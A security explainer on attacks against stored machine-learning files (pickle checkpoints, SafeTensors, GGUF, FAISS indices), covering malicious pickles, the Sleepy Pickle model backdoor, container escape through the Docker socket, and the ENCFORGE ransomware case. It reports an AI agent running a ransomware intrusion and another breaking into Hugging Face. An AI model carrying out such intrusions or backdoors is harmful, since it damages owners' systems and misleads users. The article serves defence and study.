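# Attacks on stored machine-learning models: file formats, vector indices, registries and shared storage

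## Model files, vector indices and the places they are kept

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from examples, called weights, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. A small image classifier may have a few million weights, and the largest language models have trillions. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, which people can then copy, rename, upload, convert, damage or lose.

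Some attackers put a program inside a model file and wait for someone else to open it. Others alter the model, copy it, or encrypt it and demand a ransom. Many organisations also keep vector indices, which are files that let software search documents by meaning. These are often stored on the same disks as the models and face the same attackers.

Much of the public sharing of models happens through Hugging Face, which runs the largest model hub (a site where anyone can publish and download models). Models there are kept in repositories, each roughly a folder with its own web page and history. Zhao, Hou and colleagues found 752,269 public model repositories in July 2024 (*Models Are Codes*, 2024), and Wu, Yang and colleagues counted 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026).

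### From the training run to the server

Picture a research lab that trains a language model, and an insurer that later wants the model to answer staff questions about policy documents.

Training takes weeks and occupies many machines at once. Every few hours, the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, usually with the extra state the training algorithm needs to resume. A crash then loses an afternoon's work instead of a month's. Serialisation turns objects in a program's memory into a file, as happens when a checkpoint is saved. Deserialisation is the reverse, and the software that reads a model or index file back into memory is the loader. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that models are saved because nobody wants to retrain them for each use. In PyTorch, a popular library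 for building models, the usual save function produces a pickle, a file in Python's built-in format that contains instructions the loader carries out.

The checkpoints go to shared storage, meaning disks or a cloud storage account that many machines reach over a network. The lab needs this because every training machine has to read the same data, and any of them may have to take over after a failure. However, one careless permission can expose everything in the folder. Clark (2026), writing for the security firm Sysdig in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, observes that companies routinely keep several specialised models on the same shared storage. The training data is commonly on the same host.

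Next the lab decides to publish the model. A private model would have gone into a model registry, an organisation's own catalogue of approved models and their versions. Zhao and colleagues use "hub" and "registry" interchangeably, but the difference matters for security because strangers can upload to a hub. The kind of storage also matters. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories, which keep a history of every change, and Storage Buckets, which are unversioned and mutable. A new file in a bucket can therefore replace an old one, leaving no earlier version to restore.

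The lab saves the weights again in the SafeTensors format for publication. Hugging Face created this format so that people could share weights without the risk of running somebody else's code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a SafeTensors file holds a header of up to 100 megabytes that describes each array of numbers, followed by the raw numbers. SafeTensors is the default format on the company's hub, and *CryptoTensors* (2025) names Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running language models, among those that read it directly.

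The insurer wants to run the model on modest hardware, which brings in another format, GGUF. It dates from August 2023 and comes from llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats, describes it as one self-contained file with the weights, the metadata and the tokeniser data (the tables for cutting text into the pieces that the model handles). Developers seldom train in GGUF. They build the model in PyTorch or something similar, and somebody converts it afterwards. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025), a comparison of processors, downloaded every model from Hugging Face as SafeTensors and converted it to GGUF for ordinary and graphics processors.

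Conversion usually also shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors that turn the 4-bit numbers back into approximations of the 16-bit ones. The converted file therefore differs from the original almost everywhere, so a fingerprint of the lab's own file cannot be used to verify it.

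That matters more because most conversions are not made by the original developers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of the Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54, or about one in 530. The figure counts conversions, not downloads, so most users may take their copies from a few well-known converters. Even so, an insurer that searches the hub for a GGUF version will mostly find conversions by people who had no part in training the model.

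The insurer's engineers download one of these copies, add it to the company's model registry and start a server that loads it. The loader runs with the server's permissions, so on a badly configured server it may be able to read the password to a customer database.

The model still has no information about the insurer's policies, so the engineers build a vector index of the policy documents. A second, much smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The engineers store the embeddings in an index built for fast comparison. When an employee asks about flood cover, the software makes an embedding of the question, finds the nearest embeddings in the index, looks up the passages they came from and passes those to the language model along with the question. FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search) is a widely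 used library for storing and searching embeddings, and its index files often end in .faiss. An index of 100,000 passages, with 768 four-byte numbers for each, takes up about 307 megabytes before compression. The small models that make embeddings are also among the most heavily used files on the hub. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads of one of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months.

### A supply chain with parts that nobody can read

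A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program from outside: third-party libraries, the tools that assemble the program, and the sites that deliver it. An attacker who corrupts one widely used part reaches everyone who uses it without breaking into any of their systems. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, released jointly with security agencies in several other countries, divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The insurer depends on all of these, and for the model it relies on at least two strangers, the lab and the converter.

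An engineer who suspects an ordinary software library can read its source code, or compare two versions line by line and ask why a line changed. Few people do this often, but the possibility makes everyone more careful. A weights file, by contrast, is a very long list of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Legitimate further training can change nearly all of them, so comparing two versions tells the engineer almost nothing.

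NCSC New Zealand says in its guidance that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. Testing, however, covers only the inputs that the tester thinks to try. The agency also describes backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave while it performs normally the rest of the time. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance.

Large model files are slow to download and inspect. Wu and colleagues found that 967,002 of the 1,935,844 repositories more than 180 days old, or about half, held at least 300 mebibytes. NCSC New Zealand points out that an attacker can hide pieces of malware among the weights or in the metadata, where antivirus software may not look. These pieces do nothing until other code collects and runs them, which is one reason it matters whether opening a file can start a program.

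According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of Hugging Face's 2.96 million public repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. This concentration helps defenders, because those roughly 44,000 repositories are few enough to examine with some care, but it also makes each of them a better target. The figures don't cover private files on a company's own storage.

### Running code, changing results, copying and destroying

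An attacker may target a model file to run code on the machine that loads it, to change what the model or the search returns, to copy the file, or to destroy it. People tend to discuss all four goals as "malicious models", which can obscure that a defense against one may not stop the others.

Running code is the best publicly documented aim of these attacks. Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps an internal mirror of Hugging Face. Over more than three months, their detector monitored more than 705,000 models on the mirror and found 91 malicious ones, roughly one in 7,700. The threats included reverse shells (connections that give a distant attacker a command line on the victim's machine), theft of browser passwords, and surveys of the system. The true number may be higher, since this kind of detector misses methods that its makers did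 not foresee. The model only carries the malicious code, so its predictions can still be excellent, which helps the attacker because useful models get more downloads.

An attacker can change a model's results without running any code. NCSC New Zealand's guidance distinguishes general damage to a model's performance, bias against particular categories of data, and the backdoors already mentioned. For example, someone with write access to the insurer's storage could replace its claims model with a version that approves any claim containing a certain odd phrase. The file would load correctly and trigger no alarm, and every number in it would be valid. The same person could instead tamper with the index so that questions about flood cover retrieve a passage about fire, and the language model would answer fluently from the wrong passage. Both examples are hypothetical. There is less public evidence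 of attackers changing results than of attackers running code, which may be because such attacks are rare or because victims have little chance of noticing them.

Stealing a file by copying it leaves the original unchanged. The nearest recent case involved datasets rather than weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The security firm Elastic, citing Hugging Face, says the customer content involved was solutions to security exercises in five datasets. Access does not necessarily mean theft, but the case shows how an attacker can run code in order to reach files. The intruder got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on a Hugging Face machine, then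 used that foothold to reach other files.

The ransomware program ENCFORGE is an example of a destructive attack. According to Clark, it encrypts pickle, SafeTensors, GGUF and FAISS files and cannot send any of them to the attacker.

SafeTensors shows why attackers' aims need separate treatment. The format guards against code execution by leaving no place in the file for instructions. But a file with altered weights is still valid SafeTensors, a stolen copy still loads on the thief's computer, and ransomware can encrypt the file like any other. Protection against those attacks has to come from outside the format, through permissions, signatures and backups.

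### Four formats compared

Researchers disagree about which formats are dangerous, mainly because they define "dangerous" differently. Casey and colleagues compare eight ways of saving a model and mark only SafeTensors as safe. Zhao and colleagues rate several others as safe from code injection, including GGUF and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. In Casey and colleagues' ONNX attack, the harmful command sits in the file's metadata, and the victim has to be tricked into loading that metadata or running a script the attacker supplies. They are right to mark ONNX as unsafe if that means any file that can take part in an attack. The table instead shows whether opening a file in the ordinary way is enough to start the attacker's program, which is more useful to someone choosing a format.

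It also leaves out mistakes in the loaders. Zhao and colleagues judged GGUF by what the format permits, but a badly written loader can make a harmless format exploitable. They make a similar point about NumPy's array files, which carry no code but need careful handling because of possible memory errors.

The file endings for the first three formats follow *PickleBall* (2025), a study of pickle security that used them to sort models on Hugging Face. Anyone can change a file's ending, so it does not prove the file's format.

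| Format and usual endings | What it holds | Who uses it | Run code on opening | Change results | Copy | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.pkl, .pt, .pth, .bin, .joblib) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, weights included | PyTorch and scikit-learn users; training checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SafeTensors (.safetensors) | Named arrays of numbers and a header describing their layout | Publishers on Hugging Face; Transformers, vLLM | No | Yes, through the weights | Yes | Yes |
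| GGUF (.gguf) | Weights, metadata and tokeniser data, often with a chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads) | People running language models locally with llama.cpp, Ollama or GPT4All | No, apart from loader faults | Yes, through the weights or the template | Yes | Yes |
| FAISS index (.faiss) | Embeddings arranged for fast search; the passages themselves are usually in another file | Builders of document search | No, though a file saved beside it may be a pickle | Yes, through the embeddings | Yes | Yes |

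## Why stolen or encrypted model files are worth money

A model file can be worth money to a criminal even if it contains no hidden code. A thief can use or sell a copy, and an extortionist can encrypt the owner's files and charge for the key. A stolen copy is worth what someone else would pay for the model, while a ransom depends on what the owner would lose without it. For example, an insurer's model for sorting claims might sell for nothing on the black market but cost the insurer several hundred thousand dollars to rebuild.

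### What a thief gains from a copy

Most of the expense of a language model comes before the weights exist, from collecting and cleaning data, running experiments that often fail, and paying for weeks of computing time. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the useful result of that work and can run the model at its full ability, given suitable hardware and software that supports the model's design. That software is free for common designs. An unusual private design gives some protection, because the thief also has to steal the code or work it out.

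The 14-gigabyte model from the previous section can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just under two minutes. A model with 400 billion weights at the same precision takes up 800 gigabytes and needs about an hour and three quarters. Someone monitoring the network should notice the larger transfer but could mistake the smaller one for a software update.

Finding the files is also easy. An attacker who gets into a storage system can list the models and indices within seconds by searching for .safetensors, .gguf or .faiss. Renaming the files wouldn't help much, since the formats are recognisable from their contents. Every GGUF file, for instance, begins with the letters GGUF.

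A thief with a copy can also do things that the owner's online service would prevent, such as training away the model's refusals, running it without logs, and practising attacks on it before trying them against the owner. A model trained on private documents may also have memorised parts of them.

However, a stolen model's value is limited. Good models are free to download, so a private one is only worth stealing if it does something the free ones can't. Its value falls as better models come out, and a legitimate company that bought it would risk a lawsuit. A criminal who just wants a capable model can more easily steal the password or access key to a commercial AI service and run up somebody else's bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

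### Attackers within reach of models

The best-known loss of model weights was a leak rather than a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, a copy of the weights appeared as a public download, and Meta had no way to recall it.

Two intrusions in 2026 brought attackers close to stored models, but neither is a confirmed theft of weights. In one, an intruder broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the other, which took place in late June.

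The attack began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models. Langflow has a web address that accepts Python code and checks whether it is valid. In versions before 1.3.0, this address required no password, and carefully written code would run during the check, so anyone who could reach the server could run programs on it. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was already old by the time of the attack. *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), a review of the case by the security company Brandefense, dates the fix to April 2025. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

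Once inside, the attacker found MinIO, a program that companies use to run cloud-style storage on their own machines, still set to its default user name and password. The attacker listed all the storage areas, including one for machine-learning files, then took a file of credentials from a different area. Clark does not report that the attacker copied any models.

This is only one attack, but the choice makes economic sense. A credentials file is tiny and may give access to several other systems, while a model is large and the attacker must find a buyer for it. The attacker also searched the server for access keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, which would let a criminal use stronger models than most companies store.

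### JADEPUFFER's first attempt at a ransom

Clark's firm, Sysdig, calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. After searching the Langflow server, the attacker moved on to a separate database server, using an administrator's password of unknown origin. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

This attack was a poor way to make money. The attacker's code created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developers' documentation. It also belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controls it.

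The odd address may have come from a language model. Clark considers this the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from start to finish. The attacker's code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, and it recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds with a fix that matched the cause. Clark explained in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person still chose the victim and set up the servers. Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. Walton thinks this person was unskilled because they lost the key and the payment address was missing.

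### From a web application to the whole disk

In July JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw, this time with the ENCFORGE ransomware. The attacker again searched for credentials, then found something more useful.

Langflow was running in a container, which gives a program its own view of the disk and the network and is meant to isolate it from the host, the machine it runs on. Docker, the software that creates and runs containers, normally works as root, the Linux account that can do anything on the machine. Other programs send Docker requests through a special file called the Docker socket, which was available inside the Langflow container.

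A program that can write to the Docker socket can make Docker start a second container with the host's entire disk attached and most of the usual isolation switched off. The program can then use that container to read or change any file on the host, including files that were invisible from the first container. Access to the socket therefore amounts to root access, with no need for the root password, because Docker performs the privileged steps. The program can also reach any shared model storage attached to the host, if the host is allowed to write to it.

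Clark points out that Langflow doesn't need to create containers, so there was no good reason for it to have the socket. The attacker spent about five and a half minutes writing and correcting scripts that used it. The last version was meant to copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan, start the encryption and count the locked files.

Updating Langflow to version 1.3.0 would have fixed the flaw the attackers used to get in, but that version is no longer safe. The security news site The Hacker News reports that CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws that attackers are using, and recommends version 1.9.1 or later.

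### What ENCFORGE looks for

ENCFORGE searches the disk for about 180 file extensions. They include .pt, .pth, .ckpt and .pkl for checkpoints, .safetensors, .gguf and .onnx for models, and .faiss for vector indices. It also searches for common training-data formats, such as .parquet and .tfrecord. Losing the training data as well makes the damage worse, because a company would normally use it to rebuild a lost model.

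Clark thinks the operator designed ENCFORGE for AI systems rather than just adapting an ordinary encryption program. ENCFORGE's list of file extensions is weak evidence for this. Clark identifies 22 of them, about one in eight, as AI or data formats. Others belong to Apple's office documents and password stores, and the Windows programs ENCFORGE is coded to shut down include Outlook and Word. Judging by the list alone, ENCFORGE could be general ransomware that covers AI files unusually thoroughly.

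The program's help text is more convincing. It explains how to add further file types, using as examples an old llama.cpp format and LoRA files, which store only the differences between a customised model and the original. Someone writing ordinary ransomware would be unlikely to think of either.

### How the encryption works

ENCFORGE uses hybrid encryption, which combines a fast method for the files with a slower one that protects the key. The general scheme has four steps:

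1. Before the attack, the operator creates a pair of RSA keys. The public key goes into the program, and the operator keeps the private key. Only the private key can open what the public key has encrypted.
2. On the victim's machine, the program creates a random key for AES-256, a fast cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.
3. The program encrypts the files with AES in counter mode. The cipher turns a series of counter values into a stream of random-looking bits, and the program combines these with the bits of the file. Doing the same again with the same key restores the original.
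4. The program encrypts the AES key with the public RSA key, keeps the result and discards the plain AES key.

The victim is left with encrypted files and an encrypted copy of the AES key needed to recover them. Studying the program doesn't help, since it contains only the public RSA key. If the victim pays, the operator can decrypt the AES key and send it back. That key is useless to other victims, so the operator can sell it without revealing the private key, which would let every victim recover their files. The operator of the June attack couldn't sell a key because none remained.

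ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which saves a lot of time when files run to many gigabytes. This is usually enough to make a file unusable. If a SafeTensors file loses its header, for example, the loader has no record of where each array starts. A specialist might be able to recover something from the unencrypted parts, but that would depend on how much of the file ENCFORGE skips, and Clark gives no figure.

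ENCFORGE has no networking code, so it can't send anything to the operator. Many ransomware gangs copy their victims' data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which gives them some leverage even over a victim with perfect backups. ENCFORGE doesn't provide that leverage. The operator could already run commands on the server, and so could have copied files by other means, but Clark found no sign of this.

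### Did ENCFORGE encrypt anyone's models?

Nearly everything known about ENCFORGE comes from Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks. Brandefense cautions that no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed the June attack. This is a reason to treat the reports with care, but not to dismiss them. Clark published fingerprints of the program and the public key inside it, so other firms can identify ENCFORGE and check how it works, though they cannot check what happened on the Langflow server.

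That server was probably a decoy, a machine that researchers leave open on purpose to watch attackers. Clark never calls it one, but Clark's account of the June attack mentions text planted on the target, and a stolen file that ended up inside a "jail" and in a log of captured artifacts. The server also still had the same flaw in July, after Sysdig had watched somebody break in through it. A real customer would presumably have fixed it by then.

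Such decoys are common. TrendAI, another security company, ran a Langflow decoy from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit the same web address. Brandefense does call the server in the Sysdig case a production system, but it relies on Sysdig's account, which applies that description only to the database server.

The database server appears to have belonged to a real victim. Clark removed identifying names from the captured code before publishing it and has not said who the owner was. ENCFORGE has no known victim. According to The Hacker News, Sysdig disclosed a single session and no evidence that anyone had used the program elsewhere. The attacker's script labeled the machine "gcp_h1", which Clark takes as a sign of a wider campaign against machines on Google's cloud, but the label could just as easily reflect a plan for one. ManageEngine, a software vendor, advises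 treating JADEPUFFER as one operator with two published campaigns, which seems about right.

ENCFORGE may not have run. The attacker tried to download it into the container, failed, and confirmed that the file was missing. The final script then tried to copy the program to the host from what appears to be the same folder, and Clark doesn't explain how the file could have got there. The script would also have counted the locked files, but Clark doesn't give the count. The Hacker News concludes that the evidence establishes an attempt at encryption but not how many files were affected. Given the failed download, the number could well be zero.

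The incident still deserves defenders' attention because someone built a working tool that picks out model files by name and tried to use it on a machine that looked like a company's AI server.

### Backups and the claim that models cannot be restored

An intact copy of a model file, kept out of the attacker's reach, restores the model exactly. But Clark argues that a backup only returns the company to the day it was made, and that rebuilding what came after may take weeks or months of training and data preparation. Clark introduces ENCFORGE more strongly, as an attack on the one thing that an organisation can't simply restore. That is wrong if taken literally, as Clark later accepts by recommending that companies keep offline or unchangeable copies.

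The narrower argument is sound for a model that is still in training or that engineers revise every week, but much weaker for a finished one. A finished model's weights don't change while it answers questions, so a copy from the day training ended is just as good a year later. A customer database is harder to protect this way because it changes every minute.

Some companies probably still lack usable copies, perhaps because training leaves behind so many large checkpoints that the whole collection seems too big to back up. Only a few of those checkpoints matter. Twelve finished models of seven billion weights each take up 168 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Twelve models ten times that size take up 1.68 terabytes, which still fits on one ordinary hard disk. The main danger is keeping the only backup on the same shared storage as the originals, where one run of a program like ENCFORGE could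 encrypt both.

### What it would cost to rebuild

Clark estimates that it would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild a company's fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model given further training on the company's own examples. The estimate covers engineers' time and several training runs at current cloud prices, and it rises with the size of the model and the complexity of the data. It is best treated as a rough starting point, because Clark doesn't break it down into hours of labour or computing that outsiders could check, and Sysdig benefits commercially if the figure looks large.

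If a company keeps twelve fine-tuned models on one shared volume and loses them all, the total loss is $900,000 at $75,000 per model, or $6 million at $500,000 per model.

That calculation assumes that the company has no good copy of any of the models, that the training data has survived, and that each model costs the full amount to rebuild. The last assumption is doubtful. Twelve models in one company often start from the same base model and use the same tools, and the engineers will remember at least some of what worked the first time. If C is the cost of rebuilding one model alone and s is the share of that work that needs doing only once for the whole group, then the total is

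C × [s + 12 × (1 − s)].

With nothing shared, this gives 12C, as before. If half the work is shared, it gives 6.5C, or between $487,500 and $3.25 million.

Backups reduce the figure much further. If the company has copies of all twelve models that lack only the last tenth of the work, the original range shrinks to between $90,000 and $600,000. If the models were finished and the copies are complete, the cost is mostly staff time and hours or days of downtime. Clark's estimate leaves out the cost of downtime, which for some businesses could exceed the cost of retraining.

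The estimate doesn't apply to a public model that the company uses unchanged, because the engineers can download it again if they know exactly which version they had and the publisher hasn't removed it. A vector index is also easy to replace if the documents are intact. At an assumed 100 passages a second, a computer would recompute the embeddings for 100,000 passages in about 17 minutes.

The estimate can also be far too low. If the training data was on the same disk and has no backup, the company must recreate it before it can retrain the model. If claims experts had spent five minutes labelling each of 20,000 past claims, repeating the work would take them nearly 1,700 hours, and some of the original records may no longer exist. The estimate also does not apply to a laboratory that trained a large model from scratch, which would have to pay much more.

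### What a ransom could fetch

The cost of rebuilding, R, limits what a victim should be willing to pay. A victim who refuses to pay the ransom, P, spends R. If payment produces a working key with probability p, a victim who pays spends P + (1 − p)R on average, because they still have to rebuild when the key doesn't work. On cost alone, paying makes sense only when P is less than pR.

If rebuilding costs $900,000 and the chance of getting a working key is 50%, the most worth paying is $450,000. If the victim can restore everything from a backup for $10,000, that falls to $5,000. In the June attack there was no chance of getting a working key, so no payment was worth making. The calculation leaves out downtime, any legal restrictions on paying, and the risk that paying will attract further attacks. Clark quotes the ENCFORGE ransom note, which contains no price, only an instruction to write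 for details, so the operator could adjust the demand to each victim.

AI agents are also making attacks cheaper. Clark argues that a ransomware attack now takes no more skill than running an agent, and that an agent running on stolen credentials costs the attacker almost nothing. With costs that low, an attacker can profit even if very few victims pay, so a small firm with one fine-tuned model and no backup becomes worth attacking.

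## Pickled checkpoints, which run instructions when they are opened

Opening a pickle can run an attacker's program even when the loader has no bugs, because the loader must follow the file's instructions to rebuild the model. *Never a dill moment* (2021), a guide to the problem by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes pickles as compiled programs for a small virtual machine (a computer simulated in software).

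### The pickle machine

The machine keeps objects in a stack and a memo while it works. The stack is a pile where it mostly adds and removes objects at the top, and the memo is a numbered list of objects it may need again. The file is a list of opcodes, short codes that each stand for one operation. The machine carries them out in order, once each, until it reaches STOP. The result is the object on top of the stack at that point.

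Suppose a developer saves a dictionary, Python's structure for pairing names with values, that records how many layers a model has: {'layers': 12}. Recent versions of Python write these instructions:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the pickle version and the length of the next block | (empty) |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | {} |
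| MEMOIZE | Notes the dictionary in the memo | {} |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text 'layers' | {}, 'layers' |
| MEMOIZE | Notes the text in the memo | {}, 'layers' |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 12 | {}, 'layers', 12 |
| SETITEM | Removes the text and the number and enters them in the dictionary as a pair | {'layers': 12} |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | (empty) |

Comments in Python's source code explain that the virtual machine that runs a pickle's instructions has no loops, tests or arithmetic. These limits make it seem too simple to be dangerous.

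Now suppose the developer saves range(0, 12), which is Python's way of writing the whole numbers from 0 to 11. Pickle has no opcode for a range. It stores the name of the built-in function that makes one, along with the arguments (the values to give that function). Without the memo steps, the file looks like this:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the version and length, as before | (empty) |
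| SHORT_BINUNICODE, twice | Adds the texts 'builtins' and 'range' | 'builtins', 'range' |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Removes both texts, imports the module called builtins and adds its range function | the function |
| BININT1, three times | Adds the start, end and step size | the function, 0, 12, 1 |
| TUPLE3 | Bundles the three numbers together | the function, (0, 12, 1) |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with those numbers and adds the result | range(0, 12) |
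| STOP | Returns the range | (empty) |

The risk comes from using STACK_GLOBAL, or its older equivalent GLOBAL, together with REDUCE. According to the manual page for Python's *pickle* module, the loader will by default import any function or class that the file names. If the file named Python's print function instead of range, with a greeting as the argument, the loader would import and call print just as it did range, and the greeting would appear on the screen. The file does not record which calls the developer wanted, so the loader has no basis for accepting range and refusing print.

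The file contains only the function's name, not its code, so an attacker can call only functions that are already on the victim's computer. This barely limits the attacker, because Python includes functions that run text as a program, and the file can supply the attacker's program as the argument to one of them. Trail of Bits adds that even an import without a call can be dangerous, since importing a module runs the code in it.

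A loader can't refuse every function call, because some harmless pickles need them. One example in Python's source code is a list containing a dictionary whose key is a few raw bytes. The two oldest versions of pickle have no opcode for raw bytes, so the file imports a text-encoding function and calls it to make the key. A defender who wants to filter pickles must therefore decide which functions to allow. Python's *pickletools* can help by listing a file's opcodes without executing them.

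### Why Python works this way

Pickle's designers could not have provided an opcode for every kind of object that Python programmers define, so a programmer can give an object a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies a function to rebuild the object and the arguments to pass to it. Programmers can also attach code that restores an object's state after loading. The Python manual gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save an open file, so when a program loads the object, the object's code reopens the text file and reads forward to the line it had reached. A security tool might well flag this behaviour, even though the programmer intended it.

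In Python 2.2 and earlier, REDUCE refused to call an ordinary function unless a programmer had marked it as safe. The developers removed this safeguard in Python 2.3, released in 2003. In their comments, they called the change the "abandonment of any pretense" that loading strangers' pickles might be safe. Nobody had done enough analysis to guarantee safety, and they knew of no use that would justify the work. The manual now warns readers to load only pickles they trust.

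Running code is therefore documented behaviour, and the security flaw is in programs that load pickles from untrusted sources. That position was reasonable when programmers mostly used pickle to pass objects between their own programs, but it is much less reasonable for model files, which people download from strangers. When Trail of Bits raised the problem with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021, the maintainers offered to consider more warnings but said users were responsible for checking where a model came from. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's load function has used a restricted mode by default.

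### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A PyTorch checkpoint is more than a bare pickle. Since version 1.6.0, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains, the save function has produced an uncompressed zip archive with these contents:

- data.pkl, a pickle of the saved object without its large arrays of numbers;
- data/, a folder with the raw numbers, one file per block of storage;
- byteorder, a note of the order in which the computer writes the bytes of a number (since version 2.1.0);
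- version, a format number for the loader.

For each block of weights, the save function writes a short reference in the pickle, giving the type of number, the quantity and the name of the file in data/. When the pickle machine reaches that reference during loading, PyTorch fetches the numbers. Almost all of a 14-gigabyte checkpoint is therefore plain numbers, as harmless as those in a SafeTensors file. The danger comes from data.pkl, which is usually tiny by comparison, but which the loader must run to put the numbers together.

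PyTorch advises developers to save only a model's state dictionary, a list of named arrays, and not the whole model object. This makes the file less dependent on a particular version of the model's code. The file still contains a pickle, and the loader still needs to call some functions to rebuild the arrays. The archive has a checksum for each entry, but this only catches accidental damage, since anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new checksum.

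Before version 1.6.0, PyTorch wrote several pickles one after another, followed by the raw numbers. The pickles held a magic number (a fixed value that identifies the format), a version number, some facts about the computer, the saved object and a list of storage names. An even older format was a tar archive (a bundle of files) with separate entries for storage, arrays and the pickled object.

Later loaders can still read these files. In an older copy of PyTorch's source code, the loader first checks for a zip archive, then tries tar, and otherwise treats the file as a series of pickles. It then checks the format by unpickling the first item and comparing it with the magic number. Any function call in the first item runs before that comparison, so a user could see an error message asking whether the file was corrupt and delete the file without suspecting an attack.

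### Starting a program when the file loads

The most direct use of a malicious pickle is to start a program on the victim's computer. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, which the security company last updated in July 2026, traces several such files to one Hugging Face account. PyTorch's load function ran the commands inside them.

Two of the files, kcp.pth and ws.pth, fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. A third, wsc.pth, downloaded its main program, a 2.8-megabyte Linux file, from the same Hugging Face repository, so this download would have looked like an ordinary visit to the hub. The program contacted a server running VShell, a tool for controlling computers remotely. The attacker hid the server's address behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays internet traffic. Suspected Chinese state hackers have used VShell, but modified copies circulate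 widely, so its presence is weak evidence of who was responsible.

All three files were too small to hold a useful model. Two were 495 bytes long, enough for fewer than 250 16-bit weights even without any instructions, and the third was about 1.5 kilobytes. Hugging Face was already showing a warning beside the files when Rapid7 looked, and Rapid7 reports no victims. The attacker may have been testing, or may have hoped that somebody would load the files without checking their size. Rapid7 also points out that intruders can use a trusted program already on a computer, in this case PyTorch, to start their malware. An attacker doing this would already have had some access to the machine, and would have used the hub only as a convenient place to keep the files.

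### Changing the model as it loads

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which the pickle rebuilds the model normally, then runs extra code that alters it in memory. The attack can work even if a firewall blocks the code's connections and a well-isolated container holds nothing worth stealing, because the model is always on the server and its answers are supposed to leave it.

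In one demonstration, the firm's researchers altered GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. They used a modified version of ROME, a method for editing a single fact in a model, to calculate a small change to the weights that made the model claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. They then attached the change to a pickle of the original model. Because the change affected very few weights, it could add less than 3 megabytes to a 3-gigabyte checkpoint. The code in the pickle also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a tester in another country might have seen nothing wrong.

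The other demonstrations replaced part of the model's code without changing its weights. One recorded what users typed and output all of it when a document contained a secret word. To collect this text, the attacker would only have needed to use the application like any other customer. Another added malicious links to the model's summaries of web pages.

Sleepy Pickle leaves the stored weights identical to the originals but adds instructions to the file, so the file's fingerprint would differ from that of a clean copy, if the user had one to compare. Trail of Bits' claim that the attack leaves no trace on the disk, and that comparing files can't reveal the changes to the model, is therefore true only of the weights. Defenders may also have to check other pickled files, such as settings or lists of labels, because a pickle that contains no model can alter one that the same program loads. In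 the second part of the post, Trail of Bits describes a variant, Sticky Pickle, that copies itself into later saved versions of the model. These were researchers' demonstrations, not attacks found on a hub.

### Sending a pickle to a running service

Some programs exchange pickles over a network, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to download a file. A recent example is LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, which had nearly 24,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News.

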